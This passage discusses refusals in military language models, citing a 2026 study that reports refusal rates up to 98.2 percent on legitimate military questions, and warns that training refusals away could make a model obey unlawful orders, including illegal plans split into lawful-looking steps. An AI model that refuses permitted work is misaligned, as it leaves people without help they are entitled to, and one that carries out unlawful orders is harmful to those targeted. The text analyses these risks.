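Military developers may want fewer refusals of any kind. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates as high as 98.2 percent on legitimate military questions and recommends aiming for zero. That goal is reasonable when a soldier needs information quickly, but training a model not to refuse could also make it more willing to carry out an unlawful order.

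These tests gave language models written scenarios and questions. A model that controls a fleet would have to identify a hospital without being told it was one, and it might receive an illegal plan as a series of orders that each look lawful. The tests also focus on armed conflict, and none appears to include an order to arrest members of Congress or stop an election.
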